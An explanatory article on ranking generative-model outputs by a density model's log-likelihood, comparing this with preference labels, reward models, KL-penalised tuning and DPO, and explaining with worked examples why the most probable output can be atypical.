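# Using a density model's log-likelihood as a preference signal for generative models

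## How a density model can rank two outputs

A generative model learns from examples and then produces new items of the same kind, such as text, images, video or building plans. Some generative models can also assign a probability or probability density to an item from any source. A model that can do this is a density model, and the logarithm of that value is the item's log-likelihood.

When a density model is trained on examples of what someone wants, the exemplars, its log-likelihood roughly measures how well a new output fits in with them. Likelihood ranking means preferring whichever of two outputs has the higher log-likelihood. Developers can use this ranking in place of human judgments when they tune a second generative model, the generator. *Representation Learning for Sequential Volumetric Design Tasks* (Alam, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed this use for building design. The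 method is attractive because examples of good work often exist already, whereas someone has to collect judgments, but a very probable output is not necessarily a good one.

### Where the log-likelihood comes from

A density model assigns every output a nonnegative value, and these values sum to one over all possible outputs (or integrate to one for continuous outputs such as images). A neural network can assign a positive number to any image, but making those numbers total one is hard because nobody can sum them over every possible image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents the main families of generative models as different ways to avoid computing that sum. The family determines whether a developer can compute the log-likelihood exactly, only approximate it, or do neither.

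Autoregressive models, which include most large language models, split an output into a sequence and predict each element from the ones before it. For text the elements are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Each prediction is a small distribution that sums to one by construction, so the log-likelihood is an exact sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

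If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole sequence has probability 0.01 and a log-likelihood of about −4.6. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

Normalizing flows are exact too. A flow is an invertible function that turns simple random noise z into an output x. To score x, one runs the function backwards, looks up the density of the z that comes out, and corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes space at that point:

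log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

In one dimension, a function that doubles every distance spreads the same probability over twice the width, so the density halves and the correction is −log 2. Invertibility restricts the network's design, and flows have been hard to scale to large images. In *STARFlow*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.8-billion-parameter flow whose high-resolution images come close to those of the best diffusion models. Their flow works on a compressed code of the image, so it gives an exact likelihood for the code, not for the pixels.

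A variational autoencoder generates an output from a hidden code. Many codes could have produced the same output, so its true likelihood is an integral over all of them, which is intractable. Developers instead use the evidence lower bound, which they can compute and which never exceeds the true log-likelihood. The gap between the two varies from one output to the next, so the bound can rank outputs in the wrong order. For example, if two outputs have true log-likelihoods of −120 and −125, and the bound falls short by 9 for the first and 2 for the second, their computed scores are −129 and −127, and the second output wrongly ranks higher.

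Diffusion models, the family behind many image generators, start from noise and remove it step by step. They also have a variational bound on the log-likelihood, but the log-likelihood can instead be estimated numerically. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes this method, which uses a deterministic equation called the probability-flow ODE to carry an image along a path to pure noise. Along that path, the log-density changes at a rate that depends on how fast neighbouring points spread apart. Summing those changes and combining them with the known log-density of the noise gives the image's log-likelihood. The result is approximate because both the learned network and the numerical solution are.

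Measuring the spreading exactly is also slow for large images, so practitioners estimate it with random probes. *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* (2025) calculates that getting within 10% of the true value nine times in ten takes at least 351 network evaluations for each point on the path, or about 20 minutes per image on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. I would treat that figure as pessimistic because it comes from a theoretical formula, not a timed run, and the paper offers a faster method of its own. Using fewer probes is faster but gives a noisier score.

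Generative adversarial networks produce samples without defining a density, so they cannot rank outputs by log-likelihood. Energy-based models can, even though they cannot feasibly compute the probability of either output. They define p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where the network computes the energy E(x) and the normalizing constant Z is intractable. Z is the same for both outputs, so it cancels when one log-likelihood is subtracted from the other.

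### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy is the average of the negative log-likelihood over a distribution's own samples. It measures how spread out the distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over samples from p, of how much higher their log-likelihood is under p than under q:

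KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) [log p(x) − log q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are the same, and its value depends on which one the samples come from. For a fair coin and a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, it is 0.51 nats when the samples come from the fair coin and 0.37 nats when they come from the biased one. For continuous outputs, the sum in its definition becomes an integral.

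Maximum likelihood, the standard method for training a density model, adjusts the model until the average log-likelihood of the training examples is as high as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the data to the model, which equals the negative of that average, minus the entropy of the data. The entropy does not depend on the model, so training can lower the divergence only by raising the average. The divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the data distribution produces, so training pushes the model to cover all the training examples, including any mediocre ones.

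### Scoring two candidates

A developer collects exemplars, without having to label anything as bad, and trains a density model on them. The developer then freezes the model so that the standard stays the same while the generator changes. This frozen scoring model processes each of the two candidates once, and the one with the higher log-likelihood ranks higher.

Suppose the two log-likelihoods are −120 and −125. The difference is 5, and e⁵ is about 148, so the first output is about 148 times as probable as the second. Both probabilities are tiny (e⁻¹²⁰ is roughly 8 × 10⁻⁵³), but that is normal for anything made of many parts, and only the comparison is informative here.

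Ranking by likelihood always picks the first output, and would do so even if the log-likelihood gap were only 0.01. The Luce choice rule, also called the Bradley-Terry model, instead assumes that a person chooses an option with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of both weights. With the two likelihoods as weights, the first output wins with probability 148 / (148 + 1), or 0.993. At a gap of 1 the probability would be 0.73, and at a gap of 0.01 it would be barely above 0.5. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call the rule a reasonable hypothesis about human raters, but say that how raters actually choose is an empirical question. For long outputs the two rules hardly differ, because total log-likelihoods can easily differ by 20, and at that gap the Luce rule picks the less likely output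 about twice in a billion trials.

### Three ways to steer a generator

The simplest use is best-of-n selection. The generator produces n candidates, the scoring model ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. As *RewardBench 2* (2025) points out, this leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so the extra work comes back with every request. *REWIND* (2026), a paper on repairing the reasoning of language models, gives a precise recipe. The model writes ten responses to a question, and the selected response is the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token:

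score(y) = (1/L) Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

L is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by L is called length normalisation. Without it, each additional token could only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The generator scores its own responses here, so the recipe shows how selection works without a separate set of exemplars.

A developer can also turn the ranking into training data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) tunes a generator on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one not. It raises the likelihood of the preferred output relative to the other, measuring both against the generator before tuning. The pairs normally come from people, but Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, made them using density. They converted responses that an online community had accepted into numerical vectors, found the 150 past conversations most similar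 to the current one, and estimated how densely the accepted responses to those conversations cluster around each candidate. The candidate in the denser region became the preferred output.

The density ranking agreed with voters in seven Reddit communities on 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the community, where chance would give 50%. A reward model trained on labelled preferences agreed on 65% to 80%. Density therefore recovered much of the signal in some communities but little in others. On a cooking forum, it reached 57%, compared with 72% for the reward model. Standard DPO also discards the size of the gap between two outputs, so it treats pairs with small and large gaps alike.

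The third use feeds the log-likelihood itself into reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an autoregressive video model on recordings of expert play and robot control, froze it, and rewarded an agent at each step with the log-likelihood of the next video frame given the frames before it. Over an episode these rewards add up to the log-likelihood of the whole video after its opening frame. (In practice they scored a compressed code of each frame and looked back over a limited number of frames.)

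They also added an exploration bonus, and the KL formula shows why. If q is the distribution of the agent's videos and p is the scoring model, then KL(q ‖ p) equals the average negative log-likelihood under p minus the entropy of q. An agent that matches the experts' behaviour therefore needs both a high log-likelihood and enough variety, but the reward alone covers only the log-likelihood.

### The usual route: preference labels and a learned reward model

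Most developers who tune a generator to human preferences start from people's choices between outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect pairwise preference labels, which record which of two outputs a rater chose, and use them to train a learned reward model, a second network that gives any output x a score r(x). Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the generator towards outputs with higher scores. Lambert notes that this pipeline is now part of a longer process that also includes training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

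The reward model usually rests on the Luce choice rule, with e^{r(x)} as the weight of an output:

P(A preferred to B) = e^{r(A)} / (e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)})

Training adjusts r until the raters' recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. The last step, reinforcement learning, maximises the average of r(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned generator and the original one. β sets how strongly this penalty holds the generator near its starting point. Dumoulin and colleagues explain that developers add the penalty so that the generator does not forget what it learned earlier. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the same equations for image generators, with pairs of images in place of pairs of answers. A log-likelihood can take the place of r(x) in the reinforcement learning step.

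The two routes differ more in their data. Preference labels require pairs of outputs and people to judge them. Gerard and Volkova argue that this is costly and, in some places, ethically fraught. Their test cases include support forums for people with eating disorders, where they worked from existing posts and signs of acceptance such as replies and upvotes. Likelihood ranking requires exemplars and unlabelled candidates to rank. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use a related reward that compares the log-likelihoods of two models. They trained on demonstrations, then took further prompts, which are much easier to get than good answers, from a preference dataset without using its labels.

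In likelihood ranking, users specify what they want by choosing exemplars or by giving the scoring model a condition, which is an extra input describing the desired output. Escontrela and colleagues gave their video model a task label, so the same movement could score well for one task and badly for another. For a language model, the prompt can serve as the condition. In the usual method, raters convey what is wanted by choosing between outputs. Their choices can express things that a set of good examples cannot, such as which of two poor answers is worse. Exemplars also carry features that the user never cared about, and the exemplars alone don't show which features matter.

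Either source can also misrepresent the preferences of the group it comes from. Gerard and Volkova warn that community acceptance reflects the members most able or willing to take part, and is not the same as endorsement. Dumoulin and colleagues find that a reward model can go wrong when its raters have diverse viewpoints but its formula assumes they all choose in the same way.

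## The mathematics connecting preferences and densities

A reward model is learned from choices and a density model from examples, but the two can hold the same information if raters follow the Luce choice rule. Dumoulin and colleagues proved this in one direction, from choices to a density. Ranking by likelihood depends on the opposite direction, from a density to choices, which needs further assumptions.

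### From choices to a density

Suppose a rater has an implicit preference distribution p*, which gives every possible output a positive probability, and chooses between two outputs by the Luce rule, with p*(x) as the weight of output x. A reward model r fitted to many such choices uses e^{r(x)} as the weight instead. Dumoulin and colleagues' first theorem describes the best possible fit. Provided that every pair of outputs has some chance of coming up for comparison, the reward model fits best when

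r(x) = log p*(x) + C

where C is the same constant for every output. The reward is then a log-likelihood, apart from a shift that affects no ranking.

The proof is short. Apart from a term that r cannot change, the training loss is a KL divergence between the rater's choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over pairs. It reaches zero only if the two agree on every pair. Under the Luce rule the odds of A against B are the ratio of their weights, so agreement means that p*(A)/p*(B) = e^{r(A)}/e^{r(B)}. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

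r(A) − log p*(A) = r(B) − log p*(B)

Since this holds whichever outputs A and B are, the difference between r and log p* must be one fixed number.

If A, B and C are the only outputs and p* gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rater picks A over B 62.5% of the time, A over C 71.4% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The log-odds are 0.51 for A over B and 0.92 for A over C. If r(A) is set to 0, r(B) is −0.51 and r(C) is −0.92. Exponentiating these values gives weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing each weight by their total gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

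Setting r(A) to 0 was arbitrary. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, the probability of the recorded choices depends only on differences between scores, so no amount of data can determine the additive constant. Turning r into a distribution also requires computing an intractable normalizing constant. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that one can avoid this by using a generative model's log-likelihood as the reward when fitting the choices. The model's probabilities already sum to one, so at the best fit the model equals p*, and a separate reward model is unnecessary.

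A one-dimensional experiment with a simulated rater checked the theorem. The rater's distribution covered the interval from −10 to 10 and had two peaks, a narrow one at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a wider one at 2.5 with the rest. The rater compared 32,768 pairs of points spread evenly over the interval, and a small neural network learned a reward r(x) from the answers. After normalisation, e^{r(x)} closely followed the rater's distribution.

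These conditions are nearly ideal because the rater obeyed the rule exactly and the data were plentiful for a single dimension. Dumoulin and colleagues note that the theorem assumes unlimited data and does not guarantee that training will find the best fit. Their language experiment used the same number of comparisons for sentences of up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, so the comparisons covered almost none of the possible sentences.

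Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) later tried harder targets with fewer comparisons in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They started from the distribution of winners (the outputs that raters chose), which differs from p*. In the three-output world, if each pair comes up equally often, the winners are 44.6% A, 32.5% B and 22.9% C, which is flatter than p*. For continuous outputs, they proved that if the candidates come from a uniform distribution, the log-density of the winners and log p* rise in the same direction at every point, but at rates whose ratio varies from point to point. Their method trains a diffusion model on the comparisons, estimates that ratio and uses it to correct the winners' density.

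The experiments used 1,000 comparisons per dimension and measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. On a two-dimensional target shaped like two crescents, the error was 0.44, compared with 1.29 for an earlier method based on flows. In 16 dimensions the improvement was much smaller, with an error of 5.00 compared with 5.50. On a ten-dimensional target, the full method did worse than the earlier one by a second error measure. The method also requires knowing how noisy the rater's choices are. Images have far more than 16 dimensions, so these results support the principle but don't show that anyone can recover a full preference distribution over images or text.

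Real raters may also break the Luce rule. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that fitting a reward model then gives the Luce probabilities closest to the raters' actual choice probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that come up more often. For example, if people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are equal. The reward model therefore predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although people have a clear preference in each.

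### From examples back to preferences

Likelihood ranking reverses the argument by treating the scoring model's log p(x) as the reward that the developer would have inferred from a rater's choices. This gives the right choice probabilities only if the exemplars follow p* and the rater follows the Luce rule. If the developer needs only the order of the outputs, p only has to rank them as p* does.

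Some papers build this link into their assumptions. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes an ideal language model whose probabilities, raised to a power γ, are the weights in raters' choices. A lower γ makes raters less decisive but keeps the outputs in the same order. At γ = 0.5, the rater above would pick A over B 56% of the time instead of 62.5%. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that standard methods already rely on similar ones without stating them, which is a fair point but not evidence that people choose this way. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) makes the link by definition, using "true human preference" to mean the distribution of the responses that an annotator preferred. It adds that this is not a universal preference.

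An output can be common among exemplars because it was often available. Suppose a generator produces A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, and the rater from the three-output world compares random pairs of its outputs. (A pair of identical outputs counts as one win and one loss for that output.) C then makes up 52% of the winners, A 26% and B 21%. A density model trained with these winners as exemplars ranks C first, even though the rater picks A over C 71% of the time.

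The losers contain the missing information. They are 68% C, 19% B and 14% A, so the ratio of winners to losers is about 1.9 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.8 for C, which is the right order. Pukdee and colleagues proved an exact version of this for data in which winners and losers come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The fitted reward is then

r(x) = log p₊(x) − log p₋(x)

up to a constant. A density model trained only on winners supplies the first term. It gives the same ranking for all pairs if p₋ is uniform, meaning that every output is equally common among the losers, but real bad outputs are rarely spread so evenly.

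Cost and copying also affect frequency. An archive of building plans may contain mostly cheap designs, and a template that a thousand architects reused counts a thousand times. Variety lowers the probability of each output by dividing the total among many. If 60% of the exemplars are good letters, each worded differently, and 40% are copies of one form letter, the form letter is by far the most probable single output. Sequence length causes a similar problem. Dumoulin and colleagues found that even a model trained only on long sentences usually favoured shorter ones.

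Dumoulin and colleagues say it is not obvious that p* would make a good generator, so even a perfect estimate of it might be the wrong target. A rater who picks B over A 37.5% of the time may like some variety or may be making mistakes. A generator should sometimes produce B if the rater likes variety, but not if the rater is making mistakes, and the recorded choices can be identical in both cases.

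### What the generator learns from the score

Even if the scoring model p is exactly right, what a generator learns from it depends on what else training rewards. Let π(x) be the probability that the generator produces x, and let p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the outputs A, B and C. Before tuning, the generator has the distribution q = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so it mostly produces C. The results below assume that the generator can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one.

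If training maximises only the average log-likelihood, Σ π(x) log p(x), the generator learns to produce A every time. The three log-likelihoods are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and an average of them is highest when all the weight is on the largest. A generator that matched p exactly would score only −1.03. The best strategy is therefore to produce the mode, the single most probable output. (If several outputs tie for the highest probability, any mixture of them is equally good.)

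Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse follows from the objective itself, not from a bad reward or too little exploration. They acknowledge that one might argue that only the best output matters for tasks such as translation or summarisation. Collapse is more troubling where tastes differ. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two responses that people prefer 51% to 49%, where maximising an accurate reward gives the 51% response every time.

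Adding the generator's entropy H(π) changes the answer:

Σ π(x) log p(x) + H(π) = Σ π(x) [log p(x) − log π(x)] = −KL(π ‖ p)

The divergence is smallest when π equals p, so the best generator is p itself. In the example, always producing A scores −0.69 and matching p scores 0. The entropy term would likewise preserve the 51-to-49 split.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the general solution, which is proportional to p^{1/α} for a log-likelihood reward and an entropy weight of α. The generator learns about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11) with α = 0.5, which is sharper than p, and about (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) with α = 2, which is flatter. Xiao and colleagues proved that, among penalties that depend only on the prompt and the generator's own probability for a response, only entropy with a weight of one makes the generator match the raters' distribution, apart from added terms that do not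 affect the optimum. Their proof assumes perfect training, and their first attempt to apply the entropy term to a small language model produced unnatural text.

Most developers instead use a KL penalty towards the starting model q. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ π(x) log p(x) − β KL(π ‖ q)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution for any reward, here log p(x). The probabilities π(x) must sum to one, so a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero gives

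log p(x) − β [log(π(x)/q(x)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(x) and absorbing everything that does not depend on x into one constant gives

π(x) ∝ q(x) p(x)^{1/β}

With β = 1, the products of q and p are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.12. They sum to 0.28, so the generator learns probabilities of about 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43. Although the scoring model ranks C last, C remains the generator's most common output because the generator started with a strong bias towards it. A overtakes C only when β falls below about 0.83.

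| What training maximises | Best generator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood alone | mode of p | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Log-likelihood plus entropy | p | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Log-likelihood with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | ∝ q p¹⁰ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Log-likelihood with KL penalty, β = 1 | ∝ q p | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Log-likelihood with KL penalty, β = 10 | ∝ q p^0.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

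No value of β makes this generator equal p, because the ratio of A to B is right only at β = 1, where the ratio of A to C is wrong. Xiao and colleagues regard the pull towards q as a bias, since q, the starting model, has not yet learned people's preferences. Korbak and colleagues view it more favourably, as Bayesian updating in which q is the prior and the reward provides the evidence. Which view is better depends on what q contains. The penalty is useful if q holds knowledge of grammar that the scoring model lacks, but it preserves an error if q merely produces C too often.

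*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and says that researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it. The paper also notes that the entropy version is the special case in which q is uniform.

*Beyond RLHF* argues that, as preference data accumulate, a KL penalty with a fixed β still keeps the generator close to q, but shrinking β towards zero makes the generator collapse onto the mode. It adds an entropy term to solve this, and proves that the generator's KL error then shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of comparisons, provided that the paper's assumption about raters holds and the comparisons cover the relevant outputs. In a toy test with ten possible outputs, the error kept falling with the entropy term but levelled off without it, even with the best β for each amount of data.

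### Other choice rules and direct preference optimization

Dumoulin and colleagues extend their theorem to a family of choice rules. In each, the weight of an output in a comparison is e^{Ω(x)}, where

Ω(x) = f(x) log p*(x) + g(x)

The function f, which must be positive, sets how strongly the log-likelihood counts for each output, and g adds a bonus or penalty that does not depend on p*. Setting f = 1 and g = 0 gives the Luce rule, while setting f to one over the number of tokens gives a length-normalised version.

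The second theorem assumes that the rater and the generator follow the same rule, with the same f and g. The generator π that best fits the rater's choices then equals p*. By the earlier argument, the two versions of Ω can differ only by a constant C, so log p*(x) = log π(x) + C/f(x). If C were nonzero, p* would be either greater than π for every output or less than π for every output. Both distributions sum to one, so C must be zero.

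DPO belongs to this family, although its inventors reached it by another route. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced it, presents it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. It starts from the KL-penalised solution for a general reward r, which is π(x) = q(x) e^{r(x)/β} / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

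r(x) = β log(π(x)/q(x)) + β log Z

This expression then replaces r in the Luce rule. Z is the same for any two responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is

P(A preferred to B) = e^{s(A)} / (e^{s(A)} + e^{s(B)}), where s(x) = β log(π(x)/q(x))

DPO trains the generator directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. It doesn't train a separate reward model because the generator and its starting point already define one. This implicit reward is the log density ratio log(π(x)/q(x)). Multiplying it by β changes its scale but not how it ranks samples.

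In the example with β = 1, the tuned generator is (0.36, 0.21, 0.43) and the original is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The implicit rewards are 0.58 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.34 for C. A leads B by 0.51 and C by 0.92, the same gaps as in log p. C has the highest log-likelihood under the tuned generator, but A has the highest implicit reward because dividing by q removes the bias inherited from the original generator.

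In this family, DPO has f(x) = β and g(x) = −β log q(x). If raters followed this rule, they would judge each output relative to how readily the original model produces it, and DPO would recover p*. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that this could happen if raters reward improvements and discount the fluency that the original model already had. If raters follow the Luce rule instead, DPO produces the KL-penalised solution again, which is proportional to q(x) p*(x)^{1/β}. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed this second result in one dimension for β = 1, 4 and 16.

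The same choices can therefore imply different preference distributions. A rater who picks A over B 62.5% of the time, A over C 71.4% and B over C 60% has p* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the Luce rule. Under DPO's rule with β = 1, the same rater has p* = (0.36, 0.21, 0.43). Exemplars drawn from the second distribution would contain C most often, so likelihood ranking would rank C above A, even though the rater usually picks A over C. Thus, if the rater does not follow the Luce rule, even exemplars that follow p* perfectly do not guarantee that likelihood ranking will match the rater's choices.

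*Beyond RLHF* offers some practical evidence on the two rules. It compared DPO with a method that replaces DPO's log density ratio with the generator's own log-likelihood, multiplied by γ. Both methods trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the log-likelihood method won 49.1% of these comparisons and DPO won 47.3%. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59.0% and 55.6%. The log-likelihood method also had an explicit KL penalty, which DPO lacks, so the gains may come from the penalty rather than a better account of how people choose.

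## Why the most likely output can be an unusual one

A generator whose only reward is log-likelihood learns to produce the mode, which is the most likely output. In the example with outputs A, B and C, the mode was also the rater's favourite. But real outputs have thousands of parts, and their mode can look unlike any exemplar even if the scoring model matches the exemplars' distribution perfectly.

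### The typical set

Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, and treat 1,000 flips as one output. With logarithms in base 2, so that each unit (a bit) is a factor of two, the sequence of 1,000 heads has a log-probability of

1,000 × log₂ 0.6 = −737

A particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has

600 × log₂ 0.6 + 400 × log₂ 0.4 = −971

All heads is the mode, and it is 2²³⁴ (about 10⁷⁰) times as probable as any one sequence with 600 heads. Its probability is still only about 10⁻²²², so nobody will ever see it. Runs with about 600 heads are common because so many sequences have about that many. Roughly 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences have exactly 600 heads, and their combined probability is 2.6%. About 95% of runs have between 570 and 630 heads.

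The typical set contains the outputs whose log-likelihood is near the average for samples. For N independent parts, each with entropy H, it is the set of outputs x that satisfy

| −(1/N) log p(x) − H | < δ

for some small margin δ. This coin has an entropy of 0.971 bits per flip. With δ = 0.02, the typical set captures about 52% of samples at 100 flips, 97% at 1,000 and virtually all of them at 10,000, because averages settle down as the number of flips grows. All heads stays outside the set at every length, since its value is 0.737 bits per flip.

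A Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions behaves the same way. If the coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the log-density at distance r from the centre is −919 − r²/2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which is highest at the centre. But the squared distance of a sample is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples typically lie at a distance of √1,000 ≈ 31.6, where the log-density is 500 nats lower. More than 99% of them lie between 29.7 and 33.5 from the centre.

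Samples from a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian lie far from the centre, where the density is highest, because there is much more volume farther out. A thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, and the density there is proportional to e^(−r²/2). The probability that a sample falls in the shell is proportional to the product of volume and density, which is largest at r = √999, or about 31.6. If the coordinates were pixel brightnesses, the centre would be a flat grey picture and every sample would look like television static.

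*Bayesian inference* (2024) concludes that in high dimensions the mode is likely to be very atypical, for both discrete probabilities and continuous densities. But the log-probabilities of real data don't always cluster around one value, as they do for coin flips and Gaussians. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found that the log-probabilities of photographs spread over an enormous range.

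Whether an atypical mode is a problem depends on what the user wants. A rater who followed the Luce rule, with the coin's probabilities as weights, would prefer all heads to any given 600-head sequence with odds of 10⁷⁰ to 1, so for that rater the mode is the best output. But a user who wants more outputs like the exemplars would find it suspicious. Theis (2024) makes this point in *What makes an image realistic?* with a program that simulates a nearly fair coin. If the program printed only 1s, we would suspect a bug, even when that is the most probable sequence.

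Theis shows that it is not enough to prefer outputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy. With a fair coin, every sequence of a given length has the same probability, so every sequence is typical, including all heads. In the Gaussian example, typicality constrains only the distance from the centre. Optimising a picture for it would adjust the contrast without producing the uncorrelated noise that real samples contain. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video models that simulate robots, likewise says that a typical sample needs a collection of statistics near their expected values.

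In a fair-coin simulation, counting heads would expose an all-heads sequence but not one that alternates perfectly between heads and tails. Adding a test for alternation would expose that one too, but every sequence exactly matches some pattern, so testing for every pattern would reject every sequence. A usable test has to treat simple patterns as more suspicious than complicated ones, which requires a measure of simplicity.

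### Code length and detail

In data compression, an efficient code assigns short codewords to probable outputs and long codewords to improbable ones. If four outputs have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Each length equals −log₂ p(x), and no code that can be decoded without ambiguity has a shorter average length for samples from this distribution. When the probabilities are not all powers of 1/2, the lengths need rounding, and continuous outputs must be rounded to a finite precision before they are coded.

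Likelihood ranking picks the output that would compress to the smaller file under a code designed for the exemplars. Every detail the scoring model cannot predict from the rest of the output adds bits, so an output with little detail tends to score high.

Suppose that half of a set of photographs are identical images of a blank wall and the other half show gravel, in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely arrangements. A correct density model gives the wall a negative log-likelihood of 1 bit and each gravel photograph 1,001 bits. If only one photograph in a million shows the wall, its negative log-likelihood rises to about 20 bits, still about 980 bits lower than that of any gravel photograph. The wall ranks first in both cases because the probability of gravel is divided among so many arrangements, just as the form letter ranked above the individually worded letters.

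The same arithmetic can put a mistake at the top. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, consider a task with M equally likely good answers, where a fraction ε of the training examples have been replaced by one of 10 bad answers. Each good answer then has probability (1 − ε)/M and each bad one has ε/10, so the bad answers become the most probable when

ε > 10 / (M + 10)

Even when bad training examples are rare, a model that matches its training data perfectly can have a bad output as its mode, the single most likely output. Suppose an input has 10 bad outputs, all equally likely, and its good outputs are also equally likely. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the mode is bad only if more than one third of the examples are bad. For a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, an error rate of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. If one example in a trillion were bad,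 the mode would be a bad abstract, although sampling from the model would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion tries.

Theis proposes to compare the code length under the scoring model with the length of the best description of any kind. For an output x and a distribution P, he defines a "universal critic":

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. A high U means that x has a much shorter description than its code under P. This is evidence that something other than P produced x, because the chance that a sample from P has a program at least k bits shorter than its code is at most 2^−k.

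A typical sequence from the 0.6 coin takes 971 bits under the coin's code, and no program that prints it is likely to be much shorter, so U is near zero. A program that prints 1,000 heads might take 100 bits. All heads would then have U = 737 − 100 = 637, which marks it as unrealistic despite its high likelihood. With a fair coin, U would be 900, so the critic would also flag all heads in this case, where the typicality test fails.

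The formula has a Bayesian interpretation. Theis rewrites K(x) as −log₂ S(x), where S is a weighted mixture of every distribution that a program can compute. Then −U(x) is log₂ [P(x)/S(x)], which equals, up to a constant, the log probability that P generated x rather than some other process in the mixture. Likelihood measures how probable x is if P produced it, but someone judging realism doesn't know whether P did.

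U removes the automatic advantage of simple outputs, but it does not measure which realistic output a user would prefer. If one exemplar in a million shows the blank wall, both the wall and the gravel are realistic, and U gives no reason to reject either.

Scoring outputs one at a time also fails to detect a lack of variety, since a generator could produce the same realistic picture every time and still score well. Theis therefore defines a score for a whole batch. As the batch grows, the average score per picture approaches the KL divergence from the generator to P, which training minimises when it rewards log-likelihood plus entropy.

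The main obstacle is that no algorithm can compute K(x) for every output. Theis presents the critic as a guide for designing practical scores and suggests using the file size from an ordinary image compressor as a rough substitute for K.

### How the choice of coordinates changes the ranking

The third problem is that a continuous density depends on the scale used to record the data, because it is probability per unit of length, area or volume.

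Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.6 at x = 0.3, so the first output ranks higher. Now record u = x² instead. (If x were the side of a square room, u would be its floor area.) To get the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which u changes with x:

p(u) = 2x / 2x = 1

The two outputs now tie. With u = x⁴ instead, du/dx is 4x³, so the density becomes 2x / (4x³) = 1/(2x²), and the second output ranks higher.

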